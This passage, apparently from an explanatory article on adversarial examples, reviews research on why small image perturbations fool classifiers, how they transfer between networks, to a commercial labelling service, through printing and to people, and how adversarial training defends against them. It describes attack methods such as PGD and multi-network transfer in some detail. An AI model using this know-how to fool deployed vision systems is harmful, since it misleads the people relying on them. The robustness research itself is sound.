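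$$\delta \ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

They compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes represented by 2 numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes by 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes by 30, whereas random directions gave about zero. The agreement is not very surprising, because this network is linear. The formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and PGD follows gradients.

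A better test was to remove the superposition by giving the layer as many numbers as there were classes. With this change, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change to an input large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

### Superposition in image networks

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 and three other collections of pictures. They inserted a narrow layer just before the logits. If superposition matters, an attack that turns a truck into a car should also raise or lower the logits of unrelated classes, according to how their directions overlap with those of the two classes. For each attack, they compared these side effects with the overlaps:

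| Width of the layer (CIFAR-10, 10 classes) | Accuracy on clean pictures | Correlation between overlaps and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The prediction works very well for networks that the narrow layer has made much less accurate, but poorly for the network with room for every class. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a wide network may use few of its dimensions. When they removed the narrow layer and strengthened the weight decay, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But at the weakest weight decay setting, the correlation was again low.

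Some ImageNet networks must represent their classes in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, because they have too few dimensions to keep the classes perpendicular. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 logits from 512 numbers. GoogLeNet computes them from 1,024, so its last layer could in principle give every class its own perpendicular direction. If superposition caused the panda's misclassification, the overlap could have been between features in earlier layers rather than between classes, but nobody has listed those features.

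Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18's earlier layers or measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. The more features overlap, the harder this should be. The autoencoders made smaller errors on networks with more adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts. But this result also fits the MIT researchers' view that adversarial training makes a network give up fragile features, because the autoencoders would then have fewer features to reconstruct.

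Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean pictures, 128 for pictures attacked with FGSM, and 351 for pictures attacked with PGD. In the first layers, FGSM increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. FGSM often succeeds against ordinary ImageNet networks, so a wrong label probably doesn't require a large increase in active features in the last stage.

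Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples, and they present it as a complement to other explanations. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that it may be the primary cause, but they concede that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

### Where the explanations disagree

| | Transfer to other networks | Adversarial training | Random noise |
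|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Likely between networks that learn the same features from similar data | Removes useful information, so clean accuracy should fall | Rarely reverses a feature, but training with noise should weaken reliance on fragile ones |
| Concentration of measure | No prediction: mistakes are close, but different networks may make different ones | Can't exceed a limit that the data set | The error rate in noise limits how far away the nearest mistake can be |
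| Superposition | Likely only if features overlap in the same way | Reduces overlap, so the network can store less | Interference mostly cancels |

Under all three explanations, random noise should be a much weaker attack than a chosen perturbation, so the fact that it is weaker doesn't favor any of them. The geometric account is the most precise here because, for half of the pictures, it limits the distance to a mistake to the flat-boundary distance. Ford and colleagues found that distance to be roughly right for most of their CIFAR-10 pictures.

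Transfer is more informative. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures, which fits the idea of shared fragile features. Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount of transfer by changing which inputs tended to occur together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred.

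These findings are compatible, since correlations in the data could determine both which features networks learn and how they store them. But Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways on the same pictures, which is hard to explain by the data alone.

If either the fragile-features or the superposition explanation is right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the MIT experiments on CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. Under the fragile-features explanation, the network gives up useful patterns, so it has less to learn from in each picture and should need more pictures. Ilyas and colleagues connect this with a theoretical model by Schmidt and others, in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one takes a number of examples proportional to the square root of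 the number of dimensions. Under the superposition explanation, the network gives up storage, so a larger network should make up for the loss.

Network size could therefore help separate the two explanations, because widening a network gives its features more room without changing the pictures. In its simplest form, the superposition account predicts that wider networks will be harder to fool even with ordinary training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* finds that PGD defeats ordinarily trained networks of every size, which counts against that simple form. But a wider network may also store more features, leaving them as crowded as before. Testing this would require a direct measure of superposition in real networks, which Gorton and Lewis say does not exist.

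## Does an image made for one network also fool other networks, cameras and people?

An attacker who can't get a network's weights can make an adversarial example using another network instead. If it also fools the target, researchers say it transfers.

### Networks that learned from different digits

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three networks, each with two hidden layers. Networks A and C had 100 units in each hidden layer, and B had 123 and 456. A and B learned from the first half of the digits, C from the second. The researchers then searched for the smallest perturbation of each test digit that would fool one network, and gave the altered digits to the other two. The table shows the share of digits that each network got wrong:

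| Change to the test digits | Distortion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
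| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Each network also got about 2% of the clean digits wrong, which accounts for most of the errors in the noise rows.

Networks A and C had the same shape but shared no training digits. The smallest perturbations that fooled A made C misclassify 5.9% of digits, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size. Enlarging them to a distortion of 0.1 raised C's error to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Enlarging probably helps because the smallest perturbation only just crosses A's decision boundary. If C's boundary lies a little further in the same direction, only the larger perturbation reaches it.

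These shared errors are evidence against overfitting as the whole cause. C learned from different digits than A did, so a perturbation that relied only on accidental patterns in A's training digits should have caused no more errors in C than noise did. But the enlarged perturbations caused 16 times as many errors in C as noise.

The choice of training digits still mattered. The enlarged perturbations made for A fooled B, which was trained on the same digits, 98% of the time. Those made for B fooled A 96% of the time but C only 22%. So some of what an attack exploits seems specific to one training set.

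Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. In a separate test on digits from the training set, perturbations made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a linear classifier 38.2% of the time. Perturbations of about the same size made for the linear classifier fooled the network only 3.9% of the time.

### Do two classifiers make the same mistake?

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether classifiers that misclassify the same image also give it the same wrong label. They made adversarial digits for a maxout network and kept the ones it misclassified. A softmax classifier with a single layer of weights gave 54.6% of these digits the same wrong label. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. These figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the digits (54.6 / 84.6).

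If two classifiers spread their errors evenly and independently over the nine wrong digits, they would agree 11% of the time. Real errors are less even, but independent errors would match 84.6% of the time only if both classifiers gave the same single label to about 92% of the digits. Some of the agreement may come from digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9.

Overfitting is a poor explanation for this result too. A deep network can bend its boundaries around accidental patterns, but a classifier with a single layer of weights has only flat boundaries, so there is no obvious reason for the two to choose the same wrong label. An RBF network, whose units are much less linear, agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for the linear explanation, but conceded that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

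Transfer also exposed a weakness in one of the tests in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". An adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the digits when FGSM used that network's own gradient, but 19.6% when the adversarial digits were made for an ordinary network. Since the digits made without its gradient did slightly more damage, FGSM can't have been finding the most damaging changes.

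### Why does a chosen label transfer less often?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured transfer between five ImageNet networks. Three were ResNets of different depths, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The researchers used 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, and for the targeted attacks they picked labels with very different meanings from the correct ones. They made perturbations either for one network or for four networks at once, and tested them on networks that they had not used in the attack:

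| Perturbation made for | Goal | Average distortion, in 8-bit steps | Success on a network not used in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong label | 23 to 24 | 61% to 95% |
| One network | A chosen label | 23 to 24 | 0% to 4% |
| Four networks | Any wrong label | 17 to 18 | 94% to 100% |
| Four networks | A chosen label | 30 to 31 | 11% to 46% |

These perturbations are large. The panda's was probably about 0.9 steps by the same measure, roughly a twenty-fifth of the size of those in the first two rows. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations below 2 steps still fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well to others. Elsayed and colleagues, who reproduce the panda figure, describe the attack's ability to fool other models as "moderate but limited". The panda image therefore probably would not have fooled many other networks, and it is even less likely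 that they would have classified it as a gibbon.

To see why chosen labels transfer so rarely, Liu and colleagues changed a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. They then mapped the label each network gave to every combination of the two changes.

The region labelled "anemone fish" had almost the same edge for all five networks. A change that took the picture out of this region for one network therefore usually did so for the others. Just beyond the edge, along the gradient, the three ResNets agreed on the wrong label, "orange". Further out, the networks disagreed. Across the whole map, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

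An untargeted attack only has to move the image across a boundary that the networks share. A targeted attack has to move it into the region for one particular label, and on a network that the attacker can't inspect, that region may be in a different place or very small.

Attacking four networks together helps because a change that exploits a peculiarity of one network has little effect on the other three. The search therefore favours changes that affect all four, and these are more likely to affect a fifth network too. For one attack that left out ResNet-101, Liu and colleagues mapped the region of images to which each network gave the chosen label. ResNet-101's region was much smaller than the other networks' regions but in nearly the same place. The larger distortion in the last row of the table doesn't explain the improvement, because increasing the distortion had not helped when they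 attacked a single network.

They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. This seems to contradict the findings above, but a step along one network's gradient can still affect another network, because even a small cosine between the gradients can matter in a space with so many dimensions. Two random directions among GoogLeNet's 150,528 input values typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 is also close to zero, yet it would make the perturbation about 19 times as effective on the other network as random noise of the same length. The result does count against the simplest version of Goodfellow and colleagues' account, in which different networks learn nearly the same weights.

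*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, cites two 2023 methods for making chosen labels transfer between networks. One uses low-frequency perturbations, which change gradually across the picture.

### An attack on a commercial service

Transfer lets an attacker target a system they can't inspect. According to Liu and colleagues, Papernot and others had already attacked services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind by training a substitute network on labels they got by querying the target. Liu and colleagues instead took pictures made for their own ImageNet networks and sent them to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service. They did this without training a substitute, and without knowing what kind of network the service used or what pictures it had been trained on.

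Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged the results by eye. Of the targeted pictures made for VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the original subject, and 2% got labels close to the target. For pictures made with four networks, these figures rose to 76% and 18%. A pug altered towards "sea lion" got "sea seal" and "ocean", and a rosehip altered towards "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, got "Buddha" and "temple". The perturbations were the same large ones as in the table, so the test doesn't show that a barely visible change would have fooled the service.

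### Printing and photographing the picture

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel value. An attacker who holds a picture up to a camera doesn't, because the printer, the lighting and the lens all change the values before the network receives them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether adversarial examples survive this, in the following steps:

1. Alter ImageNet photographs with FGSM, with many small steps away from the correct label, or with many small steps towards the least likely label.
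2. Print the clean and altered versions on an office printer.
3. Photograph the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance.
4. Use codes printed in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures automatically.
5. Classify the results with Inception v3, the network for which they had made the perturbations.

They took no special measures to help the perturbations survive. For each attack and budget, they used 102 randomly chosen pictures and calculated a destruction rate. This is the share of successful attacks that stopped working after the picture had been printed and photographed, so that the network gave the correct label again. The other percentages in the table are shares of correct labels:

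| Attack | ε, in 8-bit steps | Clean, photographed | Altered, as a file | Altered, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 8 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% | 33.3% |
| FGSM | 4 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| FGSM | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Small steps, any wrong label | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Small steps, any wrong label | 8 | 72.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
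| Small steps, any wrong label | 4 | 63.7% | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Small steps, any wrong label | 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 8 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 86.3% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| Small steps, least likely label | 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

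Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio conclude that an attacker using FGSM with a budget of 16 could expect the network to mislabel about two thirds of the photographs of altered pictures. That figure includes ordinary errors, since the network also mislabelled a fifth of the photographs of unaltered pictures. The attack itself lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, compared with 11 points at a budget of 2. The attack towards the least likely label was the most damaging when the network received the image files directly, but after photography it lowered accuracy by only 1 point at a budget of 4. Each test used about 100 pictures, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

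The attacks that worked best on image files were therefore the least likely to survive being photographed. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, whereas the iterated attacks produce a finer pattern that doesn't always use the full ε and depends more on exact pixel values.

The researchers then applied some of the effects of photography, one at a time, to adversarial images made with a budget of 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the attacks made with FGSM or with small steps away from the correct label, and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the iterated attacks.

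Blur can greatly weaken a perturbation because averaging makes opposite changes in neighbouring values partly cancel. Suppose a perturbation changes a row of values by +4, −4, +4, −4 and so on. A blur that averages each value with its two neighbours reduces the size of every change from 4 to about 1.3. If the perturbation had raised the whole row by 4, the same blur would leave the change at 4. Brightening the picture adds the same amount to every value, so it preserves both patterns, apart from any clipping.

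In a second experiment, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio let the attacker choose the pictures, keeping only those that the network labelled correctly when clean and mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.8 when altered. The network mislabelled photographs of 95% of the pictures altered with FGSM at a budget of 16, but only 12.5% of those altered towards the least likely label. For the iterated attacks, this selection raised the destruction rate in most cases. The researchers suggest that these attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that photography destroys. The selection may also have favoured pictures that are easier to recognise when photographed, since the network correctly labelled photographs of more than 89% of the clean pictures in these groups.

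The researchers also showed some printed pictures to a phone app that used a different network. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but misclassified altered versions. This showed that an altered image can fool a different network even through a camera, but the researchers didn't measure how often this happens.

The panda image is not suitable for this kind of test. Its perturbation was probably less than half the smallest perturbation limit in the table, and may be lost when the image is saved as an 8-bit file, which is what a printer would receive.

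Attackers who plan for the camera have used much larger changes. Sharif and colleagues fooled face-recognition systems with printed spectacle frames. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount. Elsayed and colleagues describe a picture of a cat altered so that a network labels it a computer even after the picture is rotated or resized, and a printed patch that makes a network output "toaster" from several viewpoints. In both cases, they noticed that people could see some resemblance to the target object in the altered picture, which suggested that such images might also affect human perception.

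### Testing the images on people

No one can compute the input gradient of a brain, so an attack on people has to rely on transfer. Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. They gave the networks an extra layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does, so the attack couldn't rely on details people don't see.

The researchers grouped ImageNet's detailed labels into six familiar classes, in three pairs: dog and cat, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage. Each of the 38 subjects saw a picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons to choose a class from the pair. The short exposure made people err even on clean pictures, so that small effects would show up in their accuracy. It also gave the brain less time to use its feedback connections, which the ten networks lack. The perturbation could change each pixel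 value by up to 32 or 40 steps on the 8-bit scale of 0 to 255, at least 35 times the probable size of the panda's perturbation.

The pictures came in four versions:

- clean pictures;
- pictures altered towards the other class in the pair, such as a cat altered towards "dog";
- the same pictures with the perturbation turned upside down before the researchers added it;
- pictures that belonged to neither class on the buttons, altered towards one of the two.

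The upside-down version shows whether the perturbation merely makes pictures harder to see. It contains the same amount of noise, but the pattern no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that had played no part in making the attack, this difference was decisive. The table shows how often they gave the attacker's chosen class:

| Network | Perturbation | Pets | Spiders and snakes | Vegetables |
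|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | Normal | 87% | 85% | 57% |
| ResNet V2 50 | Upside down | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception v3, also trained on adversarial images | Normal | 89% | 87% | 74% |
| Inception v3, also trained on adversarial images | Upside down | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The effect on people was in the same direction but much weaker. Most subjects were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the clean ones, and most were less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation. For pets and vegetables, the difference between the normal and upside-down versions was large enough that it would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. For spiders and snakes, the difference was on the border of statistical significance. Elsayed and colleagues show the average rates in a chart rather than as numbers.

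When neither button was correct, people in all three groups pressed the one for the class the attacker was aiming for more than half the time. Poorer picture quality can't explain this, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was statistically significant only when people answered quickly.

With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections may make people more robust, or that people may have weaknesses of their own that an attack computed on networks without feedback doesn't find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

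In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied people without this time pressure and found, as the title indicates, that their perception shifted too. They contrast this influence with a network confidently relabeling an elephant as a clock, when a person might dismiss the same perturbation as a flaw in the picture.

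### Is a shifted choice the same as being fooled?

GoogLeNet could have given any of 1,000 labels to the altered panda, and it gave "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%. A person who has to press one of two buttons may lean towards the attacker's class without believing that the picture shows it. Suppose that a perturbation settles the answer in a share q of the trials and that people guess at random in the rest. They will then choose the attacker's class at a rate of

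$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2}$$

A rate of 55% would mean that the perturbation had determined one answer in ten. With enough trials, that would be strong evidence that the perturbation influences people, but far less than it influences the networks in the table above.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a "Cannot tell" button to the buttons for the ten classes. Participants can look at each digit or CIFAR-10 picture for as long as they like. Without the extra button, someone who recognised nothing would have to guess and would be right about 10% of the time, and the researchers couldn't tell these correct guesses from recognition.

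People may also predict a network's mistake without making it themselves. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, a 2019 study, found that people reliably anticipated the labels machines would give to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. A person can guess the label without seeing that object in the image. The result therefore suggests that people and networks can pick up some of the same features, but not that the images fool both.

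A 2020 paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, questions even this degree of similarity. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and on the few answers available. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the available answers, the attack and the network's training data, agreement fell almost to chance. People seldom agreed with the machine's label even when several networks had confidently given an image the same label.

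This criticism is weaker against Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, because the upside-down control used the same answers and photographs. Colour or texture in the perturbation could still have contributed to the bias when neither button was correct.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images near a network's boundary between two classes, such as frog and turtle, and uses them to steer individual people towards one answer. People took longer to respond to the images on which their answers varied more. Because these images are already ambiguous, steering someone's answer to them is easier than making them misread a clear photograph.

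In another study, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether pictures had been altered, with budgets from 1 to 8 steps. The instructions showed an image changed by 8 steps as an example of a highly perturbed one. People can notice such a change and still name the subject correctly, so a survey of this kind measures whether the change is visible rather than whether it causes errors.

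Informal evidence suggests that changes of that size can occasionally alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attack on a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of a picture to resist adversarial examples. With an L∞ budget of 8 steps, the attack changed the label of one picture from "house" to "road". When people at a lecture saw attacked images and a short list of classes, they agreed with the attacker's label. This is a weak test, for the reasons the 2020 paper gives. If a controlled experiment confirmed the result, researchers could no longer assume that changes within 8 steps leave a picture's correct label the same, and some attacks they now count as successful would be changes to what the picture shows.

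## Are current classifiers still fooled by changes this small?

Changes as small as the one made to the panda picture still fool networks trained in the ordinary way. Researchers can train a network to withstand such changes, and on most pictures the best of these networks also withstand changes several times larger. But they classify adversarial pictures less accurately than people do, and the training usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered pictures.

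The budgets below use a pixel scale from 0 to 1, where one 8-bit step is 1/255. On that scale, the panda's perturbation probably had an L∞ norm of about 0.9/255 and an L2 norm of about 1.4.

### Ordinary training

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. It tests them with AutoAttack, which tries four attacks on each picture. An ordinary network on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but none under attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

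That budget is about nine times the panda's. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used a much smaller one on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. The budget was 0.25, presumably in the L2 norm on the scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a fifth of the length of the panda's perturbation:

| Network, ordinary training | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack |
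|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 41.36% |

The attack overturned between 31% and 50% of the correct labels.

Models that learn from both pictures and text have the same weakness. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, labels a photograph by finding the best-fitting phrase. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tested it on 1,000 pictures from each of several collections, with L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The original CLIP was more accurate on clean pictures than the versions with extra training against attacks, but had no robustness at either budget.

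Some defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and intervene only when it classifies a picture. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tested one of these, TTE, on 12 collections, using a PGD attack with ten steps. TTE preserved CLIP's accuracy on clean pictures, but accuracy under attack was below 10% at a budget of 4/255 and close to zero at 16/255.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures, whereas adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as

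$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For a classifier with two classes and one layer of weights, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the labels be y = 1 and y = −1, and the score w·x + b. The correct label's lead is y(w·x + b), and the worst perturbation reduces it by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

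With 784 weights of average size 0.05 and a budget of 0.25, the attacker can remove 9.8 from the lead. Training therefore favors small weights. Weight decay also shrinks them, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it keeps doing so after the correct label has enough of a lead, whereas the pressure from the formula above fades. When they applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network's error on its training digits stayed above 5%. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well on the same kind of network.

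A deep network has no such formula, so the training program has to search for the worst perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues do this on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Add a random perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 to each picture in a small batch.
2. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 that raise the loss, returning the perturbation to the budget after each one.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, together with a term that protects accuracy on clean ones.
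4. Keep the perturbations fixed and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this total.
5. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

The program has to make new perturbations each time because it made the old ones for weights that have since changed. With ten attack steps, each weight update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single FGSM step instead. They trained on MNIST with ε = 0.25, weighting the losses on clean and FGSM digits equally. This reduced the network's error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained in the same way averaged 0.78%. Error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

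Training can curve a network's loss so that FGSM's single step fails to fool it, while attacks with several steps can still succeed. In 2017, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry and others, replaced the single step in training with PGD, which takes several steps from a random starting point. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 44.04% of the pictures correctly when RobustBench later tested it with AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

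One-step training remains attractive because it takes little computation, and newer versions do well against small perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one such method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM scored 22.68% and ten-step training scored 23.78%. At 32/255, the scores fell to 0.00% and 4.13%, respectively.

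Even at 8/255, fast training can collapse without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, none of its four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The only method in the comparison that did better used several attack steps and needed several times as much computation.

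Further training on adversarial examples also makes CLIP more robust. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), AutoAttack reduced the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.00%, while the best retrained version scored 46.19% under the same attack.

### The best scores so far

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The newest of these networks dates from 2024. The leading networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both use MeanSparse, a method that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) apply to a network after adversarial training. It averages each set of values inside the network, then replaces any value close to the average with the average itself. This blocks small variations, which the researchers expect to carry little useful information.

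| Test | Network | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Mądry and others, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
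| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An attacker can still make either leading classifier mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. In both cases, the limit on how much the attacker can change an image is well above the change made to the panda, and the ImageNet limit is about four and a half times that change.

Bunzel compared how accurately robust networks and ordinary networks of exactly the same design label clean pictures. On average, the robust networks were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The leading robust network on ImageNet is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design.

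The cost depends strongly on the budget. These are the ResNet-50 results from *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, with each robust network tested at the budget used in its training:

| Training budget | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.00% | 45.92%, at 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 79.28% | 73.60% |
| 0.5 | 77.16% | 68.44% |
| 1 | 74.30% | 60.86% |
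| 3 | 69.88% | 47.54% |

At the smallest budget, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by almost 28 points without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. If these are L2 budgets, the panda's perturbation falls between the last two rows, where adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 5 to 9 points.

### Would more data and larger networks be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures resembling those in CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas to the losses. For perfect synthetic pictures, one of these formulas is

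$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

The formulas helped the researchers choose better combinations of N and D. A network with 79 million weights beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point with the same amount of training computation. But the researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their own record network. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

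They also asked why accuracy would level off at 90%. Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled their best network, and on average got about 64% right. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers attribute the limit to the attack, which sometimes changes what a picture shows. They classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because people could no longer reliably recognise the original subject. In 39% of those, most people chose the same wrong label as the network, whether confidently or not. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. So the benchmark exaggerates the room for improvement, but a gap of 17 points remains between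 the network and people.

The sample was very small, with only three people, all from the team that built the network. The attack seems to explain only part of their errors. They scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions of the same pictures, which means they still got roughly one in nine of those wrong. On that estimate, ordinary mistakes account for about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost.

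In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested how scale was related to robustness in 36 modern classifiers. They used visible changes, such as coloured geometric patterns, with no limit on their size. The rate at which these changes fooled classifiers was 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with ten times as many weights. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these figures don't cleanly separate the two effects. Six people labelled pictures overlaid with one of the most damaging patterns, and their accuracy averaged above 93% even when the pattern was most opaque.

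Robust networks can also disagree with people about pictures that no one has attacked in the usual way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that split pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers, so that one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match a person's choice, but none of the four did clearly better than the rest. Seventeen other robust networks, which provide a fairer comparison, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

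### Why do defences fail when others test them?

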